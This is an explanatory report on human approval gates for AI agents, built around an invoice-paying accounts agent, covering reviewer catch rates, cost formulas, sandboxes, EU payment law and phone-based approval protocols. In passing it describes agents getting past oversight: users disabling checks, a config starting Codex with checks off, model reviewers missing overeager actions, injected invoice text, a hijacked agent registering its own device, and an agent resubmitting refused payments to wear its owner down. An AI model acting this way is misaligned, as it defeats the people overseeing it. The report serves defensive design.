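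The researchers tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full log of events. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from the full invoice data and would now go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether the action broke the rules.

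| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving people more information produced most of the improvement and roughly doubled the time they took. It is unclear whether the consequence statement helped further. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than without it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in each design. A single sentence may be too short to explain how such steps combine.

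The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters more when harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those shown the consequence prompt would refuse about three more harmful requests than those shown the short description, but also about 58 more harmless ones. In practice, people who knew that nearly every request was harmless would probably be less suspicious and refuse fewer of both kinds.

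Other experiments suggest that this suspicion matters a great deal. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and volunteers shown the shortest prompt still refused 45% of those. In Yan's experiment, seven of 18 requests were bad, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of overreach. Anthropic's testers saw just one bad request in a session that could run to more than 50, and they refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The studies differ in many other ways, which could also explain the gap. But the pattern fits the browser data, where people heeded the warnings that were usually right.

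A consequence prompt also depends on software that can work out the consequence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make others. In a separate test of 120 harmful requests, it identified 107, missed seven and could not decide on six. If the monitor misses a violation, the prompt may describe a harmful action as an ordinary one, and a reviewer who trusts the summary could do worse than one reading the raw log, which would be another case of automation bias. The researchers therefore link every statement in a summary to the events behind it, and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

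Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted attacks, this cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. If software can reliably identify a violation, it makes little sense to show it to a person and hope that she refuses. They suggest sending people the cases the monitor cannot decide, with a note of what evidence is missing.

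A much simpler monitor would be enough for the invoice. If the prompt only asks "Pay €4,200 to this supplier?", the owner has to find the supplier's old account number herself. If the invoice were forged, a better prompt would show her that the last six payments to this supplier went to a different account, and that the new number comes from an email that arrived this morning. She could open both records from the prompt to check.

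### Checking partway through a task

Another option is to ask less often, but at well-chosen moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, choose those moments to save time. Each check takes a few seconds, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to find it, correct it and wait while the agent repeats the work. Their method estimates how likely each step is to fail and how long checking, finding a mistake and repeating the work would take, then places the checks to minimise the expected total time.

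In a test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the checks added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because people had fewer steps to review.

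Every task in this comparison contained a mistake. When an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only add time, so a more reliable agent would need fewer of them. The settings were based on an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step, which means the agent would complete a whole task without a mistake only about one time in three.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, and did not test whether people caught more harmful actions. Their participants also knew they were looking for mistakes. The finding that shorter checks are easier is still useful for safety, because a reviewer who has to look back over 16 steps is more likely to give up. But checking a step after it has run is too late for a payment. The accounts agent can match invoices with orders and prepare the transfers, but the owner should check its work before any money leaves.

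### Showing whether an action can be undone

Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed judged a request partly by whether they could undo the action. One relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to delete things himself. The researchers recommend telling users in the prompt whether and how they can undo the action, and adding a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if they can't. They did not test this. The warning would probably work best if it appeared on few requests, because users would soon become as used to a warning on every payment as they are to the prompt itself.

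Zhong and colleagues would rather make more actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can see and undo what each command changed, and the user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

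In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the job, so they left them for the user to find. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user.

With this approach, the user answers one question about results instead of many about commands, and results are easier to judge. The user still has to read the list, though, and could miss a harmful change among hundreds of good ones. The accounts agent can similarly save its payments as drafts, which the owner can correct or delete until she releases them to the bank.

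## How many actions should be held for a person?

The firm's owner could have the gate hold every action the accounts agent takes, or only the release of a payment. Holding everything gives the highest coverage, meaning the share of an agent's actions that go to a person for review. But the share of harm that a gate prevents depends on two other numbers:

```
share of harmful actions stopped
    = share of harmful actions held × catch rate
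```

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the harmful actions shown to her that she refuses. If the gate holds every action and the tired owner's catch rate is 5%, she stops 5% of all harmful actions. If the gate instead holds one action in ten, including 90% of the harmful ones, and her catch rate is 17%, she stops about 15% of all harmful actions with a tenth of the requests.

### When one action is worth holding

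Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful. If it is harmful and runs, the firm loses L. If it is harmless and runs, the firm gains V. Letting it run without asking is worth, on average:

```
(1 − p)·V − p·L
```

If the gate holds the action, the approver refuses it with probability r if it is harmful (the catch rate) and with probability f if it is harmless. The review and the delay cost c whatever the answer is. Holding is then worth:

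```
(1 − p)·(1 − f)·V − p·(1 − r)·L − c
```

The second amount is larger than the first, so the gate should hold the action, when:

```
p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V
```

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is the burden of asking plus the value lost when the approver refuses a good action.

For the €4,200 invoice, assume that the payment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the owner catches 17% of wrong payments, and the money can't be recovered. Two minutes of her time cost €1, and she refuses 2% of good payments. A good payment is worth €40 to the firm (V), because it avoids a late fee and saves her from making the transfer herself. V excludes the €4,200 itself, which the firm would still owe after a mistaken refusal and could pay later. Review prevents an average loss of €3.57 and costs €1.80, so the gate should hold the payment. For a €60 payment with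 the same chances, review prevents an average loss of only five cents.

On these assumptions, only payments above about €2,100 are worth holding, so the owner's €500 limit looks too low. That limit would be about right if one payment in 50 were wrong, or if she caught 70% of the wrong ones. A careful reviewer should get more requests than a careless one, because each request prevents more harm. A prompt that shows her when the account number has changed would also make smaller payments worth holding.

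The test compares holding an action with letting it run, and omits the option of denying it outright. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing €10,000, which is an average loss of €100. A reviewer who catches 17% of the harm prevents €17 of that loss, which easily justifies holding the action for review, but €83 remains. If the action is worth less than €83 to the firm, the rules engine should deny it.

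### When more requests weaken each review

The catch rate probably falls as the number of requests grows. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue causes the decline, each new request also weakens the review of the others.

Let S be the average loss at stake in the requests already in the queue, found by adding up p·L for each of them. If one more request lowers the catch rate from r to r′, that request is worth adding only when:

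```
r′·p·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V + (r − r′)·S
```

The last term is the protection that the other requests lose. It can be much larger than the other costs, as an example with 100 actions a day shows:

| | Risky actions | Routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 10 | 90 |
| Chance that each is harmful | 1% | 0.01% |
| Loss if harmful | €10,000 | €1,000 |
| Average loss per day without review | €1,000 | €9 |

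If the gate holds only the ten risky actions and the owner catches 17% of the harm, she prevents about €170 of losses a day. If it holds all 100 and her average catch rate falls to 8%, she prevents about €81. If her catch rate falls evenly with each added request, adding the first routine request to the queue prevents an average loss of 1.7 cents but adds €1 to the losses she misses among the risky ones.

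These figures are illustrations, and the 8% is an assumption. An owner would average 8% if she caught 17% of the harm in her first 25 requests and 5% in the other 75. If her attention lasted for 50 requests, the average would be 11%, and holding everything would avert €111. The long queue would avert more than the short one only if the average stayed above 16.8%.

Other assumptions would reverse the result:

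- The owner's attention does not fall. At a steady 17%, holding everything averts €171.53, so she gains €1.53 a day from 90 extra reviews. Even at ten seconds each, they take 15 minutes.
- She sees the risky requests first. Fatigue then affects only the routine ones. This is possible with a daily list, but not if the agent needs each answer before it can continue.
- The rules sort actions badly. If six of the ten risky actions pass as routine, holding the other four averts only €68.
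- Routine actions are more dangerous than they look. At the same loss of €1,000, their chance of being harmful would have to be about 1.25%.

The firm's most realistic worry is that its rules will sort actions badly, because a forger tries to make an invoice look routine. That is a reason to improve the rules before adding approval requests.

The example may also understate the advantage of a short queue. Each of the ten risky actions has a one in 100 chance of being harmful, compared with an average of about one in 900 across all 100 actions. People pay more attention to warnings that are often right, so the owner might read ten requests more carefully than the first ten in a queue of 100.

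### How friction moves risk elsewhere

The discussion so far assumes that the owner answers every request, however badly, but many users of programming agents turn off the prompts or click "don't ask again". A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with checks turned off.

Others write a rule so broad that few prompts remain. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets some typed commands run without approval. In 5% of cases the rule allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed everything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Both percentages appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

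Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests harm security because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules like these or approve commands they don't understand.

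These habits reduce the share of harmful actions that the gate holds. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and harm is equally common in all sessions, a gate that catches 17% of the harm in the remaining sessions stops less than 13% overall. Unlike a careless click, which affects one action, a broad rule affects every later action it covers.

In the example, the short queue prevents €170 of losses a day. If one more routine request adds a one-in-1,000 chance that the owner switches off the gate, it costs an expected 17 cents a day in lost protection, ten times the loss it could prevent.

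It is unclear from the counts why people bypass the checks. Some may turn them off inside a sandbox, where that can be sensible. Both companies also published their figures while promoting a replacement for manual approval. But the broad rules are a problem whatever people's reasons for using them, because they let harmful commands run as easily as harmless ones.

### Cutting the queue with a sandbox

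A sandbox can remove requests without anyone having to judge them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Needed to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Refused by the model reviewer | 7 |
| Put to the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. Auto-review, OpenAI's model reviewer, approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

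The sandbox made the queue about 14 times shorter by limiting what an action could damage, which lowers L in the formula. A sandboxed agent can still delete the wrong file in its working folder, but it cannot reach the company's network. The reduction from 720 requests to three depends on the judgement of a reviewer model. That model missed about one in ten overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, so its 713 approvals may include mistakes.

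The reviewer had already refused the three requests that reached the user. The user can rescue useful work by answering them, but cannot catch anything harmful among the 713. To catch harm, a person has to see some actions that the reviewer would allow.

OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the proportions depend on the task and how the sandbox is set up. Codex does most of its work on files in one folder. The accounts agent works with a mailbox and a bank, so more of its actions would have to leave the sandbox. It could still draft payments inside the sandbox, so the owner would review only the release of the money.

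Some companies choose by hand which actions a person must see. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. The engineer who built it dropped it when auto mode became available, but he still reviews the agent's comments on other people's code before they are posted.

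A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Gusto, the payroll software company, an engineer checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, where a mistake could be catastrophic. These cases are weak evidence that auto mode is safe, because Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers. They do show that people who dislike prompts still want to see actions that affect others or could do great damage.

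### How European law limits payment checks

European payment law involves a similar trade-off for the public. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) normally requires customers to confirm an electronic payment with two independent proofs, such as their phone and a fingerprint, which is known as strong customer authentication. For online payments, the confirmation must also be tied to the payee and the amount.

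Asking for two proofs at every ticket barrier would be impractical, so the rules allow exemptions. EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), a joint publication of the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, describes several:

- Small sums: contactless and small online payments can go through without authentication until their number or running total reaches a limit.
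- Familiar payees: customers can put a payee on a trusted list, or set up a series of recurring payments, by authenticating once.
- Low measured fraud: a payment provider with a low fraud rate can exempt online payments of up to €500 that its analysis rates as low risk.

Other exemptions cover unattended terminals such as toll gates, transfers between a customer's own accounts at one provider, and secure payment systems used by companies.

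The exemptions for small sums and familiar payees resemble the owner's rules on amounts, daily totals and known payees. The limit tied to measured fraud goes further, because a provider loses the freedom to skip the check if its customers suffer more fraud. A provider that uses an exemption is also liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so it has a reason to weigh convenience against fraud. By contrast, the maker of an agent may bear none of the loss when a user allows too much.

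Because of the exemptions, customers authenticated only about 40% of electronic card payments in 2024, but those payments made up about 64% of the total value.

#### What the fraud figures can show

According to EBA (2025), payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. That was only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. For cards, EBA and ECB report fraud of €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value paid.

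Within the EEA, the fraud rate for card payments without authentication was twice the rate for those with it. The two groups contain different payments, so this doesn't show that authentication halves fraud. Providers choose many of the exempt payments because they look safe, and if they choose well, the comparison understates the effect of authentication. Other differences could make it overstate the effect. For example, online card payments generally have more fraud than payments in shops, so the comparison also depends on the share of each in the two groups.

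A firm that compares its held and automatically approved actions could find more harm among the held ones because its rules correctly hold the riskier actions. Similarly, authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, which the EBA and ECB attribute to the kinds of transfer involved. Customers authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt ones go to the customer's own accounts or through secure company systems.

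The figures also suggest that a small amount alone doesn't make a payment low-risk. Small online card payments exempt from authentication had a fraud rate of about 0.1% by value in 2024, several times the rate for contactless payments in shops. Transfers exempt because the payee was on a trusted list also had a higher fraud rate than transfers in general, although the rate was still very low. This is a reason for the owner to be cautious about a rule that lets through every payment to a known supplier.

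Authentication does little to protect a customer who has been deceived, as with the forged invoice. In 2024, fraudsters manipulated the payer in more than half of fraudulent bank transfers by value. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, so the owner has reason to assume the firm would not get its €4,200 back.

#### The rules in force

PSD2 still governed these payments in early December 2026. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, on 29 October. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

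The agreed text still requires more than one proof, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona. It clarifies the exemptions for low-risk payments, trusted payees and small sums.

Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer in euros, according to The Paypers. If the account on a forged invoice is not in the supplier's name, the bank can warn the owner. Software can check every transfer this way, and the owner has to read a warning only when the details don't match.

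### Few holds or many?

An agent that takes a long series of actions can produce more approval requests than anyone can read, so many proposals reserve human approval for certain cases. Singapore's government framework for agents lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

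Some proposals would also give an agent more freedom once it has worked reliably, but rare errors take a long time to measure. If the owner thoroughly checks 300 risky actions and finds none harmful, she can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful actions is below about 1%. At ten a day, that takes her a month, and a 1% chance of losing €10,000 still justifies a hold. To show with the same confidence that the rate for routine actions is below the assumed 0.01%, she would have to check about 30,000 of them and find none harmful, which would take 333 days at 90 a day. If the agent's developer changes the model in the meantime, the old record may no longer apply.

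A payment provider can measure its fraud rate because it handles so many payments. A small firm has to guess, or rely on figures from the agent's developer, whose other customers may use the agent differently.

This is a serious argument for reviewing more actions, because if nobody knows how dangerous the routine ones are, nobody can be sure that the gate is holding the right ones. An attacker who learns the €500 limit can send an invoice for €480. An owner who sees only unusual payments may also lose her sense of what a normal one looks like and become worse at judging the unusual ones.

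Supporters of a short queue can reply that an attacker could exploit wide review too, by making the agent send dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. They can add that people may supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's research on Claude Code found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption helps only if the user is watching and the action is slow or reversible, so it would come too late for a bank transfer.

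The disagreement depends partly on whether wide review has to happen before the action. The owner could check a random sample of small payments at the end of each week, when neither a supplier nor the agent is waiting for her. She would find some of the rules' mistakes and stay familiar with ordinary payments. She could not stop the payments in the sample, so this suits only losses the firm can afford. Large or irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand, and for those a short queue is better in this example, provided that the rules identify most of the dangerous ones.

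### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

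Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

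Article 14 will probably not cover the accounts agent, because paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the listed uses. Where the article does apply, it requires effective oversight, so holding every action would not be enough to comply if the reviewers approved nearly all of them unread. But it sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how many requests one person may receive.

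## How does a held action reach a phone, and how does the answer get back?

Suppose the gate holds the €4,200 payment while the firm's owner is visiting a customer. If she can answer only at her desk, the supplier waits, and she may loosen her rules to avoid the same delay next month. An approval app lets her answer from her phone, but the request then passes through computers the firm doesn't control.

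A typical path has six steps:

1. The gate saves the payment request and the state of the agent's task, then pauses the task.
2. An approval server creates a record with the payment details, an identifier and an expiry time.
3. The server asks Apple's or Google's push service to send a notification to the owner's phone.
4. The owner taps the notification. The approval app opens its own authenticated connection to the server and fetches the details.
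5. She approves or refuses, and the app sends her answer over the same connection.
6. The server checks that the request is still open and records the answer. The gate then releases or cancels the payment.

Resuming the agent needs care because it may have done some of its work before the pause. In one of Cloudflare's designs, approval restarts the agent's program from the beginning. The system takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of making those calls again, then makes the approved call. Without the log, a restarted accounts agent could repeat payments it had already made.

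The third step is the least reliable. Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs* describes the company's push service as "best-effort", which means it may delay, reorder or drop notifications. If a phone is offline, Apple stores only one notification per app, usually the latest, for up to 30 days. If the gate holds three payments while the owner's iPhone is off, she may see a notification for only one of them. The app should therefore list every pending request whenever she opens it.

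Google's service, Firebase Cloud Messaging, stores messages for up to 28 days by default. A returned message identifier means the service has accepted the message but may not have delivered it, according to Firebase's *Set the lifespan of a message*. Firebase (2025) warns that Android's battery-saving features can delay normal-priority messages, so an approval request needs high priority. The push service's reply doesn't show that the owner has seen the request; the first reliable sign is the app fetching the details.

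### Why the notification should carry only a pointer

The notification can be a short message, such as "A payment is waiting", with the request's identifier, and the app can then fetch everything else. This is safer than putting the whole payment and an "Approve" button in the notification.

Apple's *Creating the Remote Notification Payload* recommends this approach. Because delivery is not guaranteed, Apple tells developers to leave sensitive data, and anything the app can get another way, out of the notification. An email app, for example, should use the notification as a signal and then fetch the message from the mail server. Apple's *Payload Key Reference* allows sensitive data only if it is encrypted or useless outside the app. An identifier meets that condition if the server gives the details only to the owner's authenticated app.

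Apple has given governments data about push notifications, in some cases including the displayed text, according to a news report that jerm (2025) reposted on a privacy forum in *Apple Gave Governments Data on Thousands of Push Notifications*. A more immediate privacy risk for the firm is that someone reads the supplier's name and the amount on a locked phone.

Encryption would solve the privacy problem, but the notification would still show the request as it was when the server sent it. If the bookkeeper has since refused the payment, the text on the owner's screen doesn't change, whereas an app that fetches the details can show that the request is closed. Apple's service also limits a notification to 4 kilobytes, which is plenty for the payment details but probably too little for the invoice and the supplier's payment history.

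The owner needs a connection to review the payment, but she would need one to answer anyway, so this is only a minor drawback of the pointer.

### A standard for asking on another device

A firm can build the approval server from scratch or use an existing protocol. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines one, known as CIBA, for cases where a request starts in one place and the user confirms it on another device. One of its examples is a customer who uses a smartphone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal.

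In CIBA's terms, the gate in the invoice example would be the client, and the approval server would be the OpenID provider, which can identify the owner and reach her phone. CIBA doesn't specify how the provider contacts the phone. *Initiate CIBA Authentication*, documentation from the software vendor cidaas, describes a service that does it by push notification.

The gate first proves its identity to the provider. It sends one hint about which user to ask, and it can add a short message and a requested expiry time. The provider replies at once with a request identifier, which must be too random to guess, and the number of seconds until it expires (120 in the specification's example).

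The gate can get the owner's answer in three ways, and has to choose one when it registers with the provider:

| Mode | How the gate gets the answer |
|---|---|
| Poll | The gate keeps asking the provider whether there is an answer. |
| Ping | The provider sends the gate the request identifier when the answer is ready, and the gate collects the answer. |
| Push | The provider sends the answer itself to the gate. |

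If the owner approves, the answer includes an access token, a credential that the gate can present to another service, such as the bank's. The identifier stops working once the gate has exchanged it for a token. CIBA has separate codes for pending, refused and expired requests, which the gate can copy into its log.

A request that expires after 120 seconds suits a customer at a till, but the owner may be in a two-hour meeting. If the firm allows four hours and the gate polls at the default interval of five seconds, it could poll up to 2,880 times for one payment. In ping mode, the gate receives one message when the answer is ready and fetches it once. As with the phone notification, the message carries only a pointer, and the gate fetches the answer over an authenticated connection.

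The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a draft set of stricter rules for financial services, bans push mode. In push mode, the provider sends tokens to an address the client owns instead of making the client authenticate to collect them. The draft warns that this may have security problems nobody has yet identified. It also requires the client to sign each request, so that the provider can keep the signed request as evidence for later audits.

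#### The binding message

CIBA's term for the short message is "binding message". In the shop example, the terminal and the phone both show a code such as W4SCT, and the customer checks that the codes match. This links the two screens. Elsewhere in this subject, "binding" means tying the approval to the amount and the payee, which the code does not do.

The accounts agent may have no first screen, because the owner is away from the computer where it runs, so the message could instead give the reason for the request. ConnectID (2026), an Australian version of the CIBA rules for sharing identity data, makes the message mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose. "Pay invoice 1047" would work. But Fernandez and colleagues recommend short, plain text because some devices have small displays, so the full payment details need to go elsewhere.

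### Describing one payment

CIBA builds on OAuth, a standard way for one program to get limited access to a user's account with another. An ordinary OAuth permission, called a scope, is broad. A scope named "payments" might let the gate make payments of any amount to any payee.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field for structured details, which CIBA requests can also include. Adapted from their example of a bank transfer, the invoice payment might look like this:

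```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "4200.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Supplier Ltd",
  "creditorAccount": {
    "iban": "DE02100100109307118603"
  },
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1047"
}
```

The provider must reject the request if it contains an unrecognised type or field, has an invalid value, or lacks a required field. If the payment type requires an account number, a request without one would therefore produce an error before it reached the owner.

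After she approves, the provider has to make the details available to the service that carries out the payment. If the bank supports the standard, it can then compare the transfer it receives with the one she approved. Otherwise, the gate has to make the comparison itself.

A correctly formatted request can still contain wrong details, such as a forger's account number in place of the supplier's. The reference field can also include text from the invoice, where a forger could write "already checked by your bookkeeper". Lodderstedt and colleagues require providers to clean the data to prevent injection attacks, but this might not remove a misleading sentence in ordinary words. The app should label the field as the supplier's text.

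The standard also leaves each service to define its own fields and decide how to display them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from June, proposes a way for software to look up which details a server expects. Until services adopt something like it, the developer of a gate has to agree on the format with each bank separately.

### Delays, duplicates and lost phones

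The whole path can fail in several ordinary ways, and the gate needs a safe response to each:

| Problem | Safe default |
|---|---|
| No answer | Send a reminder, then ask another authorised person. Cancel the payment when the request expires. |
| Late answer | Reject it, and create a new request if somebody still wants the payment. |
| Two approvers, either of whom can decide | The first valid answer closes the request for both. |
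| Two approvers who must both agree | Count each person once, and cancel after one refusal. |
| Duplicate delivery | Show one request, accept one answer and make one payment. |
| Lost phone | Cut off the phone's access, cancel its open requests and ask again on another registered device. |

The gate should keep its own clock in case no answer comes. In ping mode, the CIBA provider doesn't have to report that a request has expired, because the gate already has the deadline. A gate that relied on such a report could wait forever. Reminders and escalation also have to happen before the deadline. Cloudflare's sample escalates after 24 hours, which is too late for a request that expires after four. The request should escalate to someone who can judge the invoice, such as the bookkeeper.

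An expired request can still appear on the phone, because Apple does not guarantee that it will discard a notification on time. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Inconsistent VoIP Push Behavior Post Network Restoration*, a developer describes call notifications that were set to expire immediately but arrived 20 to 30 seconds later. The server therefore has to check whether the request has expired when an answer arrives.

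An answer that arrives before the deadline may still be out of date. If the gate sends the request at 9 am and the owner approves it at 1 pm, the bookkeeper may have paid the invoice by hand by then. Before the gate releases the money, it should check again whether the payee is blocked or the invoice has already been paid. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, recommends a similar check when an agent requests access to company data. After approval, a separate service confirms that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority.

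If the owner refuses the payment just as the bookkeeper approves it, the server has to finish processing one answer before it starts on the other, or both phones could show success. A firm that prefers caution to speed can require both people to approve. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers rejects a second approval from the same person. Its data format includes a list of refusals, but the approval code never reads that list, so the developer has to add a rule that one refusal cancels the request.

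The server should also take each person's identity from their login. In another Cloudflare sample, the approval screen sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks the button, so the log would not show who approved a forged invoice.

Duplicate notifications are mostly a nuisance, and Apple lets the server give them a shared identifier so that they appear as one. A duplicate payment is much worse, and it can happen if the bank makes the transfer but its reply gets lost and the gate sends the instruction again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. The bank's service would have to recognise retries in the same way. If it can't, the gate should mark the payment as uncertain and wait for someone to check the account.

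The owner of a lost or stolen phone needs a way to cut it off without having it in hand. Google's push service reports an error once it finds that the user has uninstalled the app, but it reports no such error for a stolen phone that still has the app installed.

Registering the replacement phone is another weak point, because whoever controls it can approve payments. The accounts agent reads the firm's mailbox, so if the approval service sends its registration link there, a hijacked agent might use the link to register its own device.

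### What login prompts have taught

Many people already get phone prompts as a second check when they log in with a password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these prompts too. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes attackers who bombard a user with prompts, a technique known as push bombing or MFA (multifactor authentication) fatigue. According to SecurityWeek, users annoyed or confused by many prompts in a short time may accept one.

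The attack can work even on people who are usually careful. If a hypothetical user refuses 99% of such prompts and each decision is independent, an attacker who sends 50 prompts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Number matching requires the user to type a number shown on the login screen into the phone app, so a careless tap isn't enough to approve a login. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) classifies this method as resistant to push bombing but still vulnerable to phishing, since a fake login page could show the victim the real number. CISA therefore recommends it as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

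These lessons are harder to apply to an agent's requests than to logins. A user knows whether she has just tried to log in, so an unexpected prompt is a warning. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), guidance from a government security team in Western Australia, says such a prompt can mean somebody already has the password. But the owner set up the accounts agent to work while she does other things, so she expects requests she didn't start and has to judge each one by its contents.

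Number matching also needs a screen that the user can see but an attacker's victim can't. If the owner has only her phone, matching a number shown there doesn't verify the invoice. The app could instead have her type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from her own records. That would make her compare the accounts, but it would be tedious for every payment, so it would suit only new or changed account numbers.

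CIBA can guard against unwanted prompts with an optional secret code, which the client must ask the user for before each request and must not store. That suits a customer standing at a till, but the owner would have to be available to give the code before the agent could ask for her approval.

A better defence for the firm is to let only its own gate send requests to the owner's phone. The financial draft also warns that a fraudster may start a request at the same moment as a genuine one. If both requests are for similar access, the user can tell them apart only by comparing the binding messages. The structured payment details would help the owner, because payments to two different accounts would at least look different if she read them.

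The gate also has to limit requests from an agent that is merely persistent. An agent that submits a slightly different payment after each refusal could wear the owner down as an attacker would. After she refuses a payment for invoice 1047, the gate should reject further payments for it until she reopens the matter.

### Approval on a phone or watch

In a July press release, Agent Approve (2026) announced an app that lets programmers approve agents' commands from an iPhone or Apple Watch. The company claims that the app works with 14 agents, including Claude Code and Codex, through the hooks built into most of them, that it encrypts requests all the way from the agent to the user's device, and that its strictest policy blocks more than 250 destructive patterns.

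According to the company, the full command and its context appear on the phone or watch, and the user approves or denies it with one tap. The founder says he knows what his agents are doing "with a glance at my wrist". A glance may be enough to see that an agent is waiting, but it is a poor basis for approving a payment, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took about half a minute per decision with the best prompt.

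A watch can show the supplier's name, the amount and even a 22-character German account number. But to spot a forgery, the owner needs to see the account used last time, the email that supplied the new number and the invoice itself, and a watch has little room for these. A phone can show them, but she would probably have to open several screens. A cautious design would let her refuse from the watch but approve only on the phone. For a new account number, the phone could require her to view the old one before approving.

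The announcement gives no figures for how quickly users respond or how many harmful commands they refuse. Faster answers alone would not show that the app helps, because people who approve requests without reading them also answer quickly. A useful test would send the same mix of harmless and harmful requests to watches, phones and desktop screens, then compare both response times and refusals.

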